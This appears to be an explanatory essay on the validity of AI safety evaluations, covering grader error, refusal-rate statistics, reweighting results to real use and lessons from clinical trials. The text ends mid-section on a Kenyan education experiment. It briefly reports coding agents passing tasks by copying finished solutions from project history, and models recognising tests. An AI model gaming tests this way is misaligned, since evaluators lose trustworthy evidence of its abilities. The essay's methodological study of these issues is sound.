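# Internal and external validity in AI safety evaluations, and who decides what result is good enough

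## What do internal and external validity mean for an AI safety evaluation?

An AI safety evaluation tests how much harm an AI system could do or help a person do. Most of these evaluations now test large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and act on a user's behalf. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) notes that every major AI laboratory publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat them as the main factual basis for oversight. A test score can therefore determine whether a model is released to the public.

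How far people can rely on a score depends partly on how the testers set up the test. Controlling the conditions tightly makes it clear what produced the result, a quality called internal validity. Making the conditions resemble real use improves external validity, meaning that the result is a better guide to what happens after release. The psychologist Donald Campbell named both qualities in 1957, and AI researchers have borrowed his terms. Methodologists still dispute whether increasing one has to reduce the other.

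### Four kinds of evaluation

A **fixed benchmark** is a set of tasks and scoring rules that stays the same for every model. An explainer from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, compares running a model on one to a student sitting an exam. Anyone can repeat the test and compare models, but developers can also train a model specifically to score well on it, and the questions may already have been in the model's training data.

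In **red-teaming**, people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully, and they adapt their attacks to that model. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) explains that evaluations in general have this limit, because a test can confirm that a model has some ability but cannot definitively show that it lacks it.

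An **agent test in a simulated environment** evaluates models that can take actions with tools, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Mistakes on live services may be impossible to undo, so testers build imitations. *ClawsBench* (2026) has mock versions of Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack. Its developers checked these against recordings from real accounts and fixed the 11 recurring kinds of bug they found.

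A **human uplift study** compares how well people do a task with and without access to an AI system. The strongest form is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns access at random. Red-teaming is no substitute because, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out, red-team reports rarely include a baseline for what motivated people could do with an ordinary web search.

### Four kinds of validity

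Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) define validity as the approximate truth of an inference. It is therefore a property of the conclusions drawn from a test rather than of the test itself, and the same test can support one conclusion well and another badly. Their textbook chapter *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity* begins with Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to solve arithmetic problems in the early twentieth century by tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to subtle cues from the researchers about when to start and stop, so the inference that he could do arithmetic was wrong even though his answers were right.

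Cook and Campbell gave the classic definitions in 1979, and *Why a Trade-Off?* (Jiménez-Buedo and Miller, 2010) quotes them. Internal validity is "the approximate validity with which we infer" that one variable causes another, or that there is no causal link when the two show no relationship. External validity is the approximate validity with which we infer that the causal relationship also holds for other measures of the cause and effect, and for other kinds of people, settings and times.

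Cook and Campbell add two more kinds of validity. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the presumed cause and effect vary together, and how strongly. With too few observations, chance can produce a difference or hide one. Construct validity concerns whether the specific thing a researcher measured represents the general concept the researcher draws conclusions about. For example, someone has to justify treating fifty multiple-choice answers as a measure of "knowledge of chemistry".

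These definitions were developed for experiments with a treatment and a comparison group. They fit a human uplift study directly, since access to the AI system is the treatment. A benchmark usually has no comparison group, so AI researchers have broadened the terms to cover it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats internal validity as the inference from a score to the ability behind it, and external validity as the inference from that ability to usefulness in the real world. Some of the failures it lists resemble Clever Hans, such as coding agents that passed a task by finding the finished solution in the project's history. The basic distinction is still between whether error or some outside factor could explain the result in the test's own setting, which is internal validity, and whether the result holds in other settings,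 above all real use, which is external validity.

### One refusal test, four faults

Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 500 harmful requests, and a second program marks each reply as a refusal or as harmful help. The chatbot refuses 99% of the requests, and the developer concludes that it is safe.

The scoring program is often another language model, and it makes mistakes. If it marks replies wrongly, the 99% is partly a fact about the scorer, and the conclusion lacks internal validity. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) includes a check for this, in which two researchers labelled 200 replies without seeing the automated labels. The scorer, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with them on 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it had called a harmful reply safe. The paper describes the resulting underestimates of harm as mild, which looks too kind. Its researchers had picked 100 replies that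 the scorer called unsafe and 100 that it called safe, so about 13 in every 100 "safe" replies were in fact harmful. If that proportion held for a model with a reported harm rate of 2%, the true rate would be nearer 15%. (It may well not hold for any one model, because the error rate could be much lower for a model that seldom produces harm.)

The grader in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) was also right about 93% of the time (329 errors in 5,000 decisions), but most of its errors were in the opposite direction, with 233 false alarms. It also missed more than half of the cases that people had labelled harmful (76 of 146). When harm is rare, a grader can be right almost always and still be bad at spotting harm.

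Even with a perfect scorer, the evaluation may lack external validity, because the 500 requests may look nothing like those the chatbot will get after release. Benchmark requests tend to be short and blunt, while a real one may come at the end of a long conversation or after many documents. Length alone can matter. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hadeliya and colleagues in which refusal rates shifted by 30 to 70% once models had more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to process. The developer's 99% could therefore be accurate for short requests but a poor guide to how the chatbot handles long ones.

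Counting refusal as safety is a construct validity problem. A chatbot that refused everything would score 100% even if it couldn't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Scorers also often count a clarifying question as a refusal, though the two are very different behaviours. Li and colleagues observe that an agent might decline to describe malicious software, yet run a command that downloads and starts it.

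Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, pull the two things apart with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to separate how well people detect something from how ready they are to report it. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, and F the share of safe requests that it refuses by mistake. Let z convert a share into the matching position on the standard normal curve. Then:

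d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first number, d′, is higher when the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones better. The second, c, is higher when the model is less inclined to refuse requests of either kind. Gupta and Tanwisuth kept the requests the same and varied the system prompt, which is the set of instructions an operator gives a model before the user writes anything. Average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and it shifted in the same direction in all 13 models. Changes in d′ were smaller and less consistent.

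In a refusal test with d′ held at 2.4, close to the averages in the study, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 raises the refusal rate from 74% to 82% for harmful requests and from 4% to 7% for harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would show a clear gain in safety, even though the model had become no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The finding is firmer for the ten open-weight models in the study than for the three proprietary ones, which cost more to run and received only 28 to 30 requests each. Such small samples threaten statistical conclusion validity. A model that gives harmful help one time in 20 would still give none in 30 harmful requests about one time in five. Larger tests can miss rarer failures in the same way. A model that complies with one harmful request in 1,000 would have about a 59% chance of refusing all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used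 set of harmful prompts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Strength in one kind of validity does not make up for weakness in another. Scoring 50,000 requests with a broken scorer gives a very precise but wrong number. A sound causal finding about a badly chosen measure is, in the words of *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), "a credible answer to the wrong question".

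### Why the line depends on the claim

Faults can be harder to classify as internal or external than the refusal test suggests. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens an agent may use on a task because tokens cost money. Suppose an agent reaches the cap halfway through a simulated attack on a computer network, and the evaluator records a failure.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that whether a budget cap undermines internal or external validity depends on what the evaluator meant to measure. If the claim is about the model's general ability to carry out cyberattacks, the cap undermines internal validity. The agent may have failed because it ran out of budget, so the result does not support the claim even under the test's own conditions. If the claim is that this model, with this software around it and this budget, fails at these tasks, the result does support it. The cap then limits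 only external validity, which is how far the result generalises, for instance to an attacker who can pay for ten times as many tokens.

Token limits affect some models more than others. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model had hit its token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and another in only 19%. Those attempts might have failed even with more tokens, but *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that larger budgets substantially improved scores in several fields, including cybersecurity, and that fixed budgets can understate ability more as models advance. For a safety claim, underestimating a model's ability is more dangerous than overestimating it.

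Every kind of validity depends on the claim being made. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Its score is reasonable evidence that it can solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The wider the gap between the measurement and the claim, the more evidence the claim needs. "The chatbot refused 99% of these 500 requests" needs little support beyond a check of the scorer, while "the chatbot is safe to release" needs a great deal. It therefore makes sense to write down the claim, including the model version, tools, budget and users it covers, before looking for faults.

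### The two parts of an acceptance threshold

Even after a sound test, some person or body has to decide whether the result is good enough. The acceptance threshold is the point at which they consider the evidence strong enough and the remaining risk low enough to proceed. It combines two judgements that are easily confused. The first is how much risk is tolerable. For example, they might accept a chatbot that gives harmful help in response to fewer than one in 100 harmful requests. The second is how much evidence they need before believing that the risk is that low. For example, they might require a test that a chatbot at or above that rate would pass less than 5% of the time.

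Kaur separates the tolerable harm rate from the evidentiary standard. If the tolerable rate is 1% and a chatbot that exceeds it may pass only 5% of the time, the test needs 299 harmful requests without a single failure. Tightening either requirement makes the test longer. If a bad chatbot may pass only 1% of the time, the test needs 459 requests. If the 5% stays but the tolerable rate drops to one in 1,000, it needs nearly 3,000. Deciding how to choose these limits is harder than calculating the number of requests.

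Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about release. One thinks harmful help in one request out of 100 is too much. The other would accept that rate but does not believe the test has shown it. More testing may persuade the second person, but it will not persuade the first, whose objection is about who would suffer the harm and what anyone gets in exchange.

The evidence part also covers more than the number of trials. The figure of 299 assumes that the scorer catches every harmful reply. If the scorer misses about half of them, as the grader that missed 76 of 146 cases did, 299 trials with no harmful replies flagged rule out only rates of two in 100 or higher. And if the requests are unlike those of real users, running more trials from the same list won't fix that.

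## Must more control mean less realism?

Test requests that look nothing like real ones can be made more realistic, but textbooks on experimental method warn that this can reduce internal validity. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, called internal and external validity "frequently at odds in that features increasing one may jeopardize the other".

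The usual explanation is that control makes a setting artificial. To know that one thing caused a result, an experimenter has to remove other possible causes or hold them constant, whereas in the outside world they are present and vary. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller quote two philosophers of science who take this view. Francisco Guala wrote that a more artificial environment is better for internal validity and a less artificial one for external validity, and Nancy Cartwright called the trade-off a "well-known methodological truism". For example, if two chatbots get the same 500 one-line requests, each in a fresh conversation, a large difference in how they respond almost has to come from the chatbots. If each instead manages a different person's mailbox for a week, a difference in how they respond might be due to differences in the mail they received.

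But Campbell and Stanley also called internal validity "the basic minimum", without which nobody can interpret an experiment. Guala agreed, writing in 2003 that it makes little sense to ask whether a result holds elsewhere before being confident that it holds in the experiment. So the same people have claimed both that the two kinds of validity compete and that external validity depends on internal validity.

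### Can both claims be true?

Jiménez-Buedo and Miller think the two claims fit badly together. If a trade-off means that every experiment is strong in one kind of validity and weak in the other, they find it implausible, given what scientists have achieved with experiments. Campbell and Stanley themselves describe a counterexample, a 1958 study by Page. In 12 school systems, 74 teachers marked an ordinary test and then rolled a specially marked die to decide which students would get written comments on their papers. The students who got comments did better on the next regular test. The die made the comparison fair, the classrooms were real, and as far as anyone could tell none of the 2,139 students knew about the experiment.

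The trade-off could instead mean that, within a given design, a researcher can gain one kind of validity by giving up some of the other. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller consider the exchange in both directions. If internal validity is a precondition for external validity, a researcher can't gain external validity by giving up internal validity, and gaining internal validity should either improve external validity or leave it unchanged. Anyone who accepts the precondition therefore seems to have to reject the trade-off.

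This argument works if internal validity is all or nothing (they list whether it is among the questions that methodologists haven't settled), but much less well if it comes in degrees. Suppose a tightly controlled test has a 95% chance of being right about its own setting, and a result that is right there has a 50% chance of also holding in real use. The chance of both is 47.5%. A looser, more realistic test might have a 70% chance of being right about its own setting and an 80% chance of carrying over, which makes 56%, so giving up some control is worthwhile. If the realistic test had only a 60% chance of carrying over, the total would be 42% and the tighter test would be better. Internal validity is still a precondition, since a test with no chance of being right about its own setting would have a total of zero however realistic it was.

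So the two claims are compatible, and the logical clash is weaker than Jiménez-Buedo and Miller suggest. Their better argument is that nobody has shown why control should lower the second number.

### What "artificial" means

Critics mean several things by "artificial". Often they mean "unlike the real world", which repeats the complaint about external validity without explaining it. Sometimes they mean that people behave differently when they know they are being studied. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller reply that this damages conclusions about the experiment as well as about the world, so the researcher gains nothing in exchange. AI models that recognise a test raise a similar problem. Critics may also mean that the researcher measured the wrong thing, for instance by treating the money that players put into a common pool as a measure of trust. That is a fault in construct validity, and it doesn't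 improve internal validity either.

The nearest thing to a real trade-off arises when a researcher fixes a condition at one value. Players in economic games are usually anonymous, while people outside the laboratory often deal with people they know. Anonymity removes one source of confusion, but it leaves open whether friends would behave the same way. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller point out that the researcher could instead match players by how well they know each other, for example, or mix friends and strangers at random. Fixing the condition limits the result, and a researcher can vary a condition without losing control of it.

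The same applies to AI. A refusal test made of one-line requests keeps every conversation at the minimum length. The evaluator could instead put each harmful request after 0, 20 or 200 earlier messages, choosing the number at random. The comparison would be just as well controlled and the result would also cover long conversations, but the test would need more runs.

Making an evaluation look lifelike may do little to help its results generalise. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), which draws on experiments on aggression, argues that whether results generalise depends on the meaning participants give to the setting and their actions, not on how closely the setting resembles everyday life. By analogy, filling a mock inbox with the misleading and half-finished messages found in real ones probably matters more than copying an email program's screen perfectly.

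### The day-care fines

Jiménez-Buedo and Miller test the standard view on a well-known field experiment that the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000. At ten day-care centres in Haifa, some parents collected their children late. In the fifth week of a twenty-week study, six of the centres introduced a flat fine for arriving ten or more minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. Lateness went up at the centres with the fine and stayed up after they dropped it in week seventeen.

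In Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation, parents hadn't known what would happen if they were late, so they had mostly been on time to be safe. They learned from the fine that the consequence was a modest sum of money. They began to treat lateness as something they could buy, and continued to do so after the fine was removed.

Jiménez-Buedo and Miller argue that this field experiment is neither weak in internal validity nor strong in external validity, contrary to the standard view of such experiments. The explanation depends on a relationship with unspoken rules, which would be hard to recreate in a laboratory, so running the study there would have weakened the causal conclusion. Gneezy and Rustichini made only modest claims about external validity. The particular details of the real setting made the result hard to generalise, because it might depend on the size of the fine, the stress of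 collecting children, or local attitudes to rules.

There is also a threat to internal validity. Parents at the fined centres could have heard that other centres had no fine and come late in protest, although protest would not easily explain why they kept coming late after the fine was removed. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller recommend repeating the experiment in other places and with other rules to address doubts about either kind of validity. They conclude that if one remedy improves both, there are no grounds for assuming a general trade-off between them.

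That conclusion seems right for a research programme, but not necessarily for a single study. Repeating the experiment in another country takes another budget and another year, so each team still has to choose between the two kinds of validity, even though the field can gain both over a decade.

The example does show that realism can help internal validity. *Why internal validity is not prior to external validity* (Persson and Wallin, 2012) describes cases where a lack of realism harmed it. Psychologists asked people questions such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, and how sure they were of each answer. People were more confident than they were accurate, which became known as the overconfidence effect. When other researchers drew the questions at random from a representative set, instead of using a list with too many hard ones, the effect disappeared.

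One could reply that the first experiments were right about those questions and wrong only about people in general. Whether that reply works depends on the claim being made, as it did with the token cap. In *Experimental practices and objectivity in the social sciences*, Jiménez-Buedo and Russo (2021) object to assuming "one experiment, one inference", because researchers with different background assumptions can legitimately draw different conclusions from the same experiment.

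An AI benchmark can go wrong in much the same way. Suppose its developers collect only attacks that succeeded against an older model, then use them to compare that model with a newer one. The older model will look worse than it would on a fresh sample of attacks, because its failures determined what went into the test. The unrepresentative choice of attacks biases the comparison within the test, even before anyone tries to generalise from it.

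### Choices that still conflict

None of this is much help to an evaluator with a month before a release date, for whom pragmatic factors are most of the problem. In a footnote, Jiménez-Buedo and Miller discuss a trade-off that Shadish, Cook and Campbell had described: organisations that let researchers assign treatments at random are probably less typical than organisations that allow only observation. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller call such factors "entirely pragmatic in the least thrilling sense of the term".

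Conversations are a good example. A real user reacts to what a chatbot says, so two chatbots that give different first answers will soon be in different conversations, and the evaluator can no longer compare how they respond to the same messages. A fixed script keeps the user's messages identical, but after a few turns they may no longer make sense as replies.

Scoring also gets harder. A scorer can mark a one-line reply fairly reliably, but has many more chances to miss something in a session where an agent takes several hundred actions. Imitation services let the evaluator restore exactly the same starting point before each run. A live service changes from hour to hour, though it also contains surprises that nobody thought to imitate.

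With a fixed budget, testing more kinds of use also makes the result for each kind less precise. If an evaluator does 600 runs on a single kind of use and sees no failures, they can rule out failure rates above about 0.5%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If they spread the same 600 runs evenly over six kinds of use and again see no failures, the limit for each kind rises to about 3%. The limit for the average of the six is still about 0.5%, so the added variety doesn't weaken a claim about the average.

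The philosopher Julian Reiss thinks that treating the whole problem as one of external validity encourages poor reasoning about evidence. He proposes reasoning about the target system with as little appeal to external validity as possible. This is good advice for evaluators, because if they start with a claim about deployed use, they can work out which conflicts between control and realism matter for that claim, and some won't.

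### Tests that are not meant to generalise

Some tests don't need to be realistic. The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in 1983 that critics were dismissing good research because its results would not carry over to real life, even though the researchers often hadn't meant them to. A researcher may want to know what can happen, even if it rarely does. Or a theory may predict what should happen in a laboratory, so the laboratory is the right place to test it.

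Mook was writing about people, but his defence fits a common kind of AI evaluation very well, the kind that tests whether a model can do something at all. For example, one genuine success in a bare test environment is enough to show that a model can find and exploit a previously unknown software flaw. The environment need not resemble a company's network.

Internal validity matters as much as ever, because the evaluator has to rule out that the model found the answer in a file or succeeded mainly because of a person's hint. A single success also does not show how often the model would succeed, at what cost, or against what defences, and a failure would prove much less.

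Mook added that artificial conditions can sometimes strengthen a generalisation. If a model completes an attack with a small budget and crude tools, an attacker with more money and better tools should find it at least as easy. This holds only if the test conditions are harder than real ones. If the evaluators gave the model the source code and switched off the defences, its success carries over only to attackers who have the same advantages.

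Chow (1987) goes further in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, arguing that imitating real life can make a test worse. He imagines someone who finds a wet freeway and wonders whether it rained or somebody washed the road. Wet streets in a nearby town would resemble the wet freeway, but somebody might have washed those too. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree look nothing like a freeway, but they are much better evidence of rain.

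The same reasoning applies when an evaluator wants to know why a chatbot refused a harmful request. The chatbot may be responding to the harm or merely to an alarming word. More realistic harmful requests won't show which, because the chatbot would refuse in either case. An odd but harmless request that contains an alarming word will, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer process. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that few users may ever ask it.

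A release decision usually needs more than proof that a model can do something dangerous. That proof may be enough to justify a safeguard if the harm would be severe. But to claim that harm will be rare among millions of users, an evaluator needs a way to estimate from the test results how often it will occur in real use.

### Reweighting a result to match real use

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that methodologists list what can go wrong when a result is applied to a new setting but seldom state what would justify applying it there. They write that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Their own work states the assumptions and derives formulas from them.

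Their simplest example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment separately for each age group. Health officials in New York, where people are older on average, want to know what the treatment would do there. They can take the result for each age group from Los Angeles and weight it by the share of New Yorkers in that group:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over every age group z

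P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and P\* for those in New York. The outcome is y, and do(x) means that researchers set the treatment to x instead of watching who chose it. The left side is the chance of the outcome if everyone in New York received treatment x.

The formula rests on two assumptions. By ordinary arithmetic, the New York result is the sum of P\*(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z | do(x)), which uses New York figures throughout. Replacing the first term with the Los Angeles figure assumes that the treatment works the same way on people of the same age in both cities. Replacing the second with P\*(z) assumes that the treatment doesn't change anybody's age, which is a safe assumption. Demographers have used this kind of reweighting for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim add an account of when it is justified.

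For an AI model, kinds of use can take the place of age groups. Suppose a model fails on 0.5% of short requests and 4% of long agent sessions, counting each request or session as one use. If 90% of the test is short requests and 10% is long sessions, the overall failure rate is:

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.85%

If real use is 40% short requests and 60% long sessions, it is:

0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 4% = 2.6%

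The model and its two failure rates are the same, but the overall rate is about three times as high. A developer who tolerates a 1% failure rate would accept the first overall figure and reject the second. The overall rate exceeds 1% when long sessions make up more than about 14% of use.

The test therefore didn't need the same mix as real use, as long as its developers reported the two rates separately and somebody knew the real mix. But it did need enough long sessions. If 200 of 2,000 tests were long sessions, the 4% comes from eight failures, and the true rate for long sessions could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7% to 7.7%. Even if the short-request rate is exact, the overall rate in real use could then be anywhere from 1.2% to 4.8%. Most of the tests should have been long sessions, because they account for most of the use and nearly all of the risk.

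The weights can be wrong too. Age doesn't depend on the treatment, but session length may well depend on the model, because people give longer tasks to a more capable agent. Records of how people used the previous model could then understate the new model's share of long sessions.

### Where reweighting breaks

Reweighting fails if real use includes something the test left out. Suppose 10% of real use is in languages the test didn't cover, and the other 90% divides between short requests and long sessions as before. The covered uses contribute 2.34 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The uncovered ones could contribute anything from nothing to 10 points, so the evaluator knows only that the total lies between 2.3% and 12.3%. Nobody expects a model to fail every time in an untested language, but that expectation isn't based on the test. Campbell and Stanley argue more generally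 that extrapolating beyond a sample means assuming one already knows the relevant laws.

Reweighting also fails if the rate within a kind of use changes outside the test. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this can happen even when the categories look right. Suppose the researchers in Los Angeles had no record of age and sorted people by language proficiency, which is correlated with age but doesn't itself change the treatment's effect. A New Yorker might then be much older than someone in Los Angeles with the same proficiency, and respond differently to the treatment. But if the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn language skills earlier, the Los Angeles result is already correct for New York, and reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. Data on proficiency alone isn't enough to tell which case applies.

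"Long agent session" could easily be a label of this kind. Perhaps agents fail because they read many unfamiliar web pages, and longer sessions tend to include more of them. If long sessions involved five such pages in the test but involve thirty in real use, the 4% failure rate no longer applies. If the rate for long sessions were 8%, the overall rate in the example would be 5% instead of 2.6%.

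Releasing a chatbot can also change its failure rates. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a research network on governance, gives the example of a training programme that gets a small group of workers into more skilled jobs. Extending the programme to every worker might achieve little, even if the first group was perfectly typical, because there are only so many skilled jobs. Similarly, one chatbot user may discover a wording that gets round the safeguards and post it online. The failure rate on short requests would then rise even though the mix of uses had not changed.

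Pearl and Bareinboim propose drawing a diagram of what causes what and marking every part that might differ between the study and the target. Leaving a part unmarked means assuming that it works the same way in both. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) give a complete algorithm for deriving the right formula from such a diagram, when such a formula exists. If every part has a mark, the experiment adds nothing to what researchers could learn from the target alone. Drawing the diagram for an AI model requires knowing a good deal about how people use the model, which is mostly guesswork before release.

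## How have medicine, economics and vehicle testing handled the choice?

Medical researchers have long had to predict from a trial how well a drug will work in ordinary use. They test it on selected patients, and doctors then prescribe it to people who may be older, sicker or worse at taking pills on time. In the 1960s two French statisticians, Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch, attributed much of the difficulty to trials whose designers had never decided what the trial was for.

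### Two reasons to run a trial

Schwartz and Lellouch (1967), in *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials*, distinguished two purposes for clinical trials. Researchers run an explanatory trial to find out whether a treatment has the effect their theory predicts, and a pragmatic trial to help someone choose between treatments.

Their example is a drug that cancer patients take for 30 days before radiotherapy to make the tumour more sensitive to it. The comparison group gets radiotherapy without the drug, and when it should start depends on what the trial is for. To find out whether the drug sensitises tumours, researchers should start radiotherapy after 30 days in both groups, so that the drug is the only difference between them. To help doctors choose a treatment, they should start the comparison group's radiotherapy at once, because no doctor would make a patient wait a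 month without a reason. The delay might do harm, so a drug that does sensitise tumours could still be a bad choice.

Both designs assign patients at random, and each gives a sound answer to its own question. To answer both questions, a trial needs three groups: drug then radiotherapy, delayed radiotherapy, and immediate radiotherapy. Such a trial is acceptable only if delaying treatment is ethical.

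The same problem can come up in AI. Suppose a developer adds a safety check that reads every draft reply and delays it by ten seconds, and some impatient users switch the check off. Comparing the new version with the old one shows what adopting the check would achieve. Comparing the new version with the old one plus a ten-second delay shows what the check achieves apart from the delay. Running all three versions measures both effects, but takes 50% more users than running two.

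Sometimes a small study inside a large one is enough. LIPID, a statin trial, had about 9,000 patients, and researchers measured the thickening of a neck artery in about 400 of them. An AI evaluator could similarly record thousands of ordinary sessions and rerun a few hundred under tight control to find out why failures happened.

Schwartz and Lellouch also reconsidered which mistakes a trial should guard against. If two treatments work equally well, a doctor can pick either without harming anyone, so the mistake that matters is recommending the worse one. A trial that guards only against that mistake can be much smaller. For an 80% chance of detecting a given difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs a number of patients proportional to (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.8. To keep the chance of picking the worse treatment at 5% when the difference is that large, it needs a number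 proportional to 1.645², or about 2.7, which is about a third as many patients.

Trial designers seem not to have taken up this idea, perhaps because drug companies usually need to show that their product is better. The idea would suit an AI developer choosing between two equally costly safety filters, but not one deciding whether to release the model at all, because the better filter may still be too weak.

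### Patients whom the trials left out

Decision makers often use explanatory trials that are poorly suited to the decision. *Making trials matter* (Treweek and Zwarenstein, 2009) cites a survey of people with asthma in the community. Across the 17 major trials behind an international treatment guideline, a median of 4% of these people met the entry criteria.

Their account of the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) is more worrying. The VIGOR trial compared it with naproxen, an older painkiller, in patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The researchers excluded anyone who had recently had a cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, and followed the rest for eight months on average. Patients on rofecoxib had more cardiovascular events, but the explanation at the time was that naproxen had protected the others. The risk became undeniable only after a later trial admitted patients at higher risk and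 followed them for longer. The manufacturer then withdrew the drug.

Treweek and Zwarenstein think a more pragmatic VIGOR would probably have spared many people the risk. That is plausible, although VIGOR did detect the danger, and the mistake was to explain it away. Wider eligibility would have helped mainly by making the innocent explanation harder to believe. Chatbot evaluators could create the same gap by leaving out users in a mental health crisis, who are hard to imitate and may be the people the chatbot is most likely to harm.

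Treweek and Zwarenstein still see a use for explanatory trials. For a treatment whose mechanism is well understood, they recommend starting with a small trial under ideal conditions. If the treatment fails even then, a larger trial is unnecessary, and if it succeeds, a pragmatic trial should follow.

### Scoring a design with PRECIS-2

PRECIS-2 is a tool for checking whether a planned trial's design fits its purpose. Loudon, Treweek and colleagues developed it with the help of more than 80 trial researchers, clinicians and policymakers, and described it in *The PRECIS-2 tool* (2015). Planners first state whether the trial is explanatory, testing whether a treatment can work under ideal conditions, or pragmatic, testing whether it does work under usual ones. They then score nine parts of the design from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic), plot the scores on a wheel, and revise any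 choice that doesn't fit the stated purpose.

The nine domains are:

- **Eligibility:** how closely the participants resemble the people who would get the treatment in usual care.
- **Recruitment:** how much extra effort goes into finding them.
- **Setting:** how far the place differs from where usual care happens.
- **Organisation:** how far the staff, skills and resources exceed the usual ones.
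- **Flexibility in delivery:** how much freedom staff have in giving the treatment.
- **Flexibility in adherence:** how much freedom participants have in following it.
- **Follow-up:** how closely researchers monitor participants.
- **Primary outcome:** how much the main result matters to participants.
- **Primary analysis:** how much of the data the researchers include.

Loudon and colleagues give a 2 for eligibility to a trial of treatments for Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis, because a senior hospital specialist had to confirm a diagnosis that family doctors usually make. They give a 5 to a lung-health trial in rural South Africa because it accepted patients on a rough clinical diagnosis, which was all that local clinics could provide.

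A trial's PRECIS-2 score depends on the decision it is meant to inform as well as on the trial itself. If researchers work only in a country's most specialised intensive care units, the setting is pragmatic for a decision about those units but explanatory for a decision about every intensive care unit. The main lesson of PRECIS-2 is therefore that researchers should identify the decision first and let it determine the design. Loudon and colleagues repeat Schwartz and Lellouch's complaint from half a century earlier that researchers who want to inform real decisions tend to design explanatory trials by default.

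The tool can be tried on an imagined AI evaluation. A developer has built an agent that answers customers' emails and pays refunds for small shops, and has to decide whether to offer it to every shop that wants it. Seven of the nine domains carry over:

| Domain | In the test | In real use | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Clear, polite requests in English, written by staff | Whatever customers send | 2 |
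| Setting | An imitation mailbox and payment system | Live accounts at thousands of shops | 2 |
| Organisation | An engineer sets up each agent | The shop owner sets it up | 1 |
| Flexibility in delivery | Fixed instructions and tools | Owners rewrite the instructions and add tools | 1 |
| Follow-up | Staff watch every session and restart a stuck agent | The owner looks in once a day | 2 |
| Primary outcome | Money or private data sent to the wrong person | The same | 5 |
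| Primary analysis | Every session counts, including crashes | The same | 5 |

Recruitment and adherence don't apply to this test because it has no human participants who could decline or give up. Loudon and colleagues leave adherence blank for surgery for a similar reason. Trials of AI with human participants can use all nine domains almost unchanged.

The individual scores are more useful than the average of about 2.6, because they separate the developer's good choice of outcome from the test conditions, which few shops will have. The design is fine for testing whether the agent can handle refunds safely under expert supervision. For the release decision, the cheapest improvement is probably to let some shop owners set up the agent themselves, still with imitation money. That would raise the scores for organisation and delivery without putting anyone's account at risk.

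Loudon and colleagues designed PRECIS-2 to assess only how well a result applies to usual care, and they tell readers to check internal validity by other means.

In medicine, ideal conditions give a treatment its best chance of showing a benefit, so they tend to overstate how well it works. They do the same for a safety filter. But when evaluators test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, expert prompting and a large budget tend to make the model look more dangerous than it would be with ordinary users. For that question, an explanatory design is usually the cautious choice.

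### One programme under two managers

Loudon and colleagues rely on judgement to decide which differences between a trial and usual care might matter. In Kenya, economists used an experiment to test whether one difference of this kind mattered. Earlier studies had found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on fixed-term contracts, with lower pay and less job security than civil servants. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested whether pupils would still benefit if the government ran the programme.

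They chose 192 state primary schools across all eight provinces and divided them at random into three groups of 64. One group could hire a contract teacher through the charity World Vision Kenya, another could hire one through the government, and the third got no contract teacher. The timing and rules were the same under both managers, and the programme ran for 17 months from June 2010.

With the charity in charge, test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations compared with the schools that got no teacher, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. With the government in charge, the gain was 0.02 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

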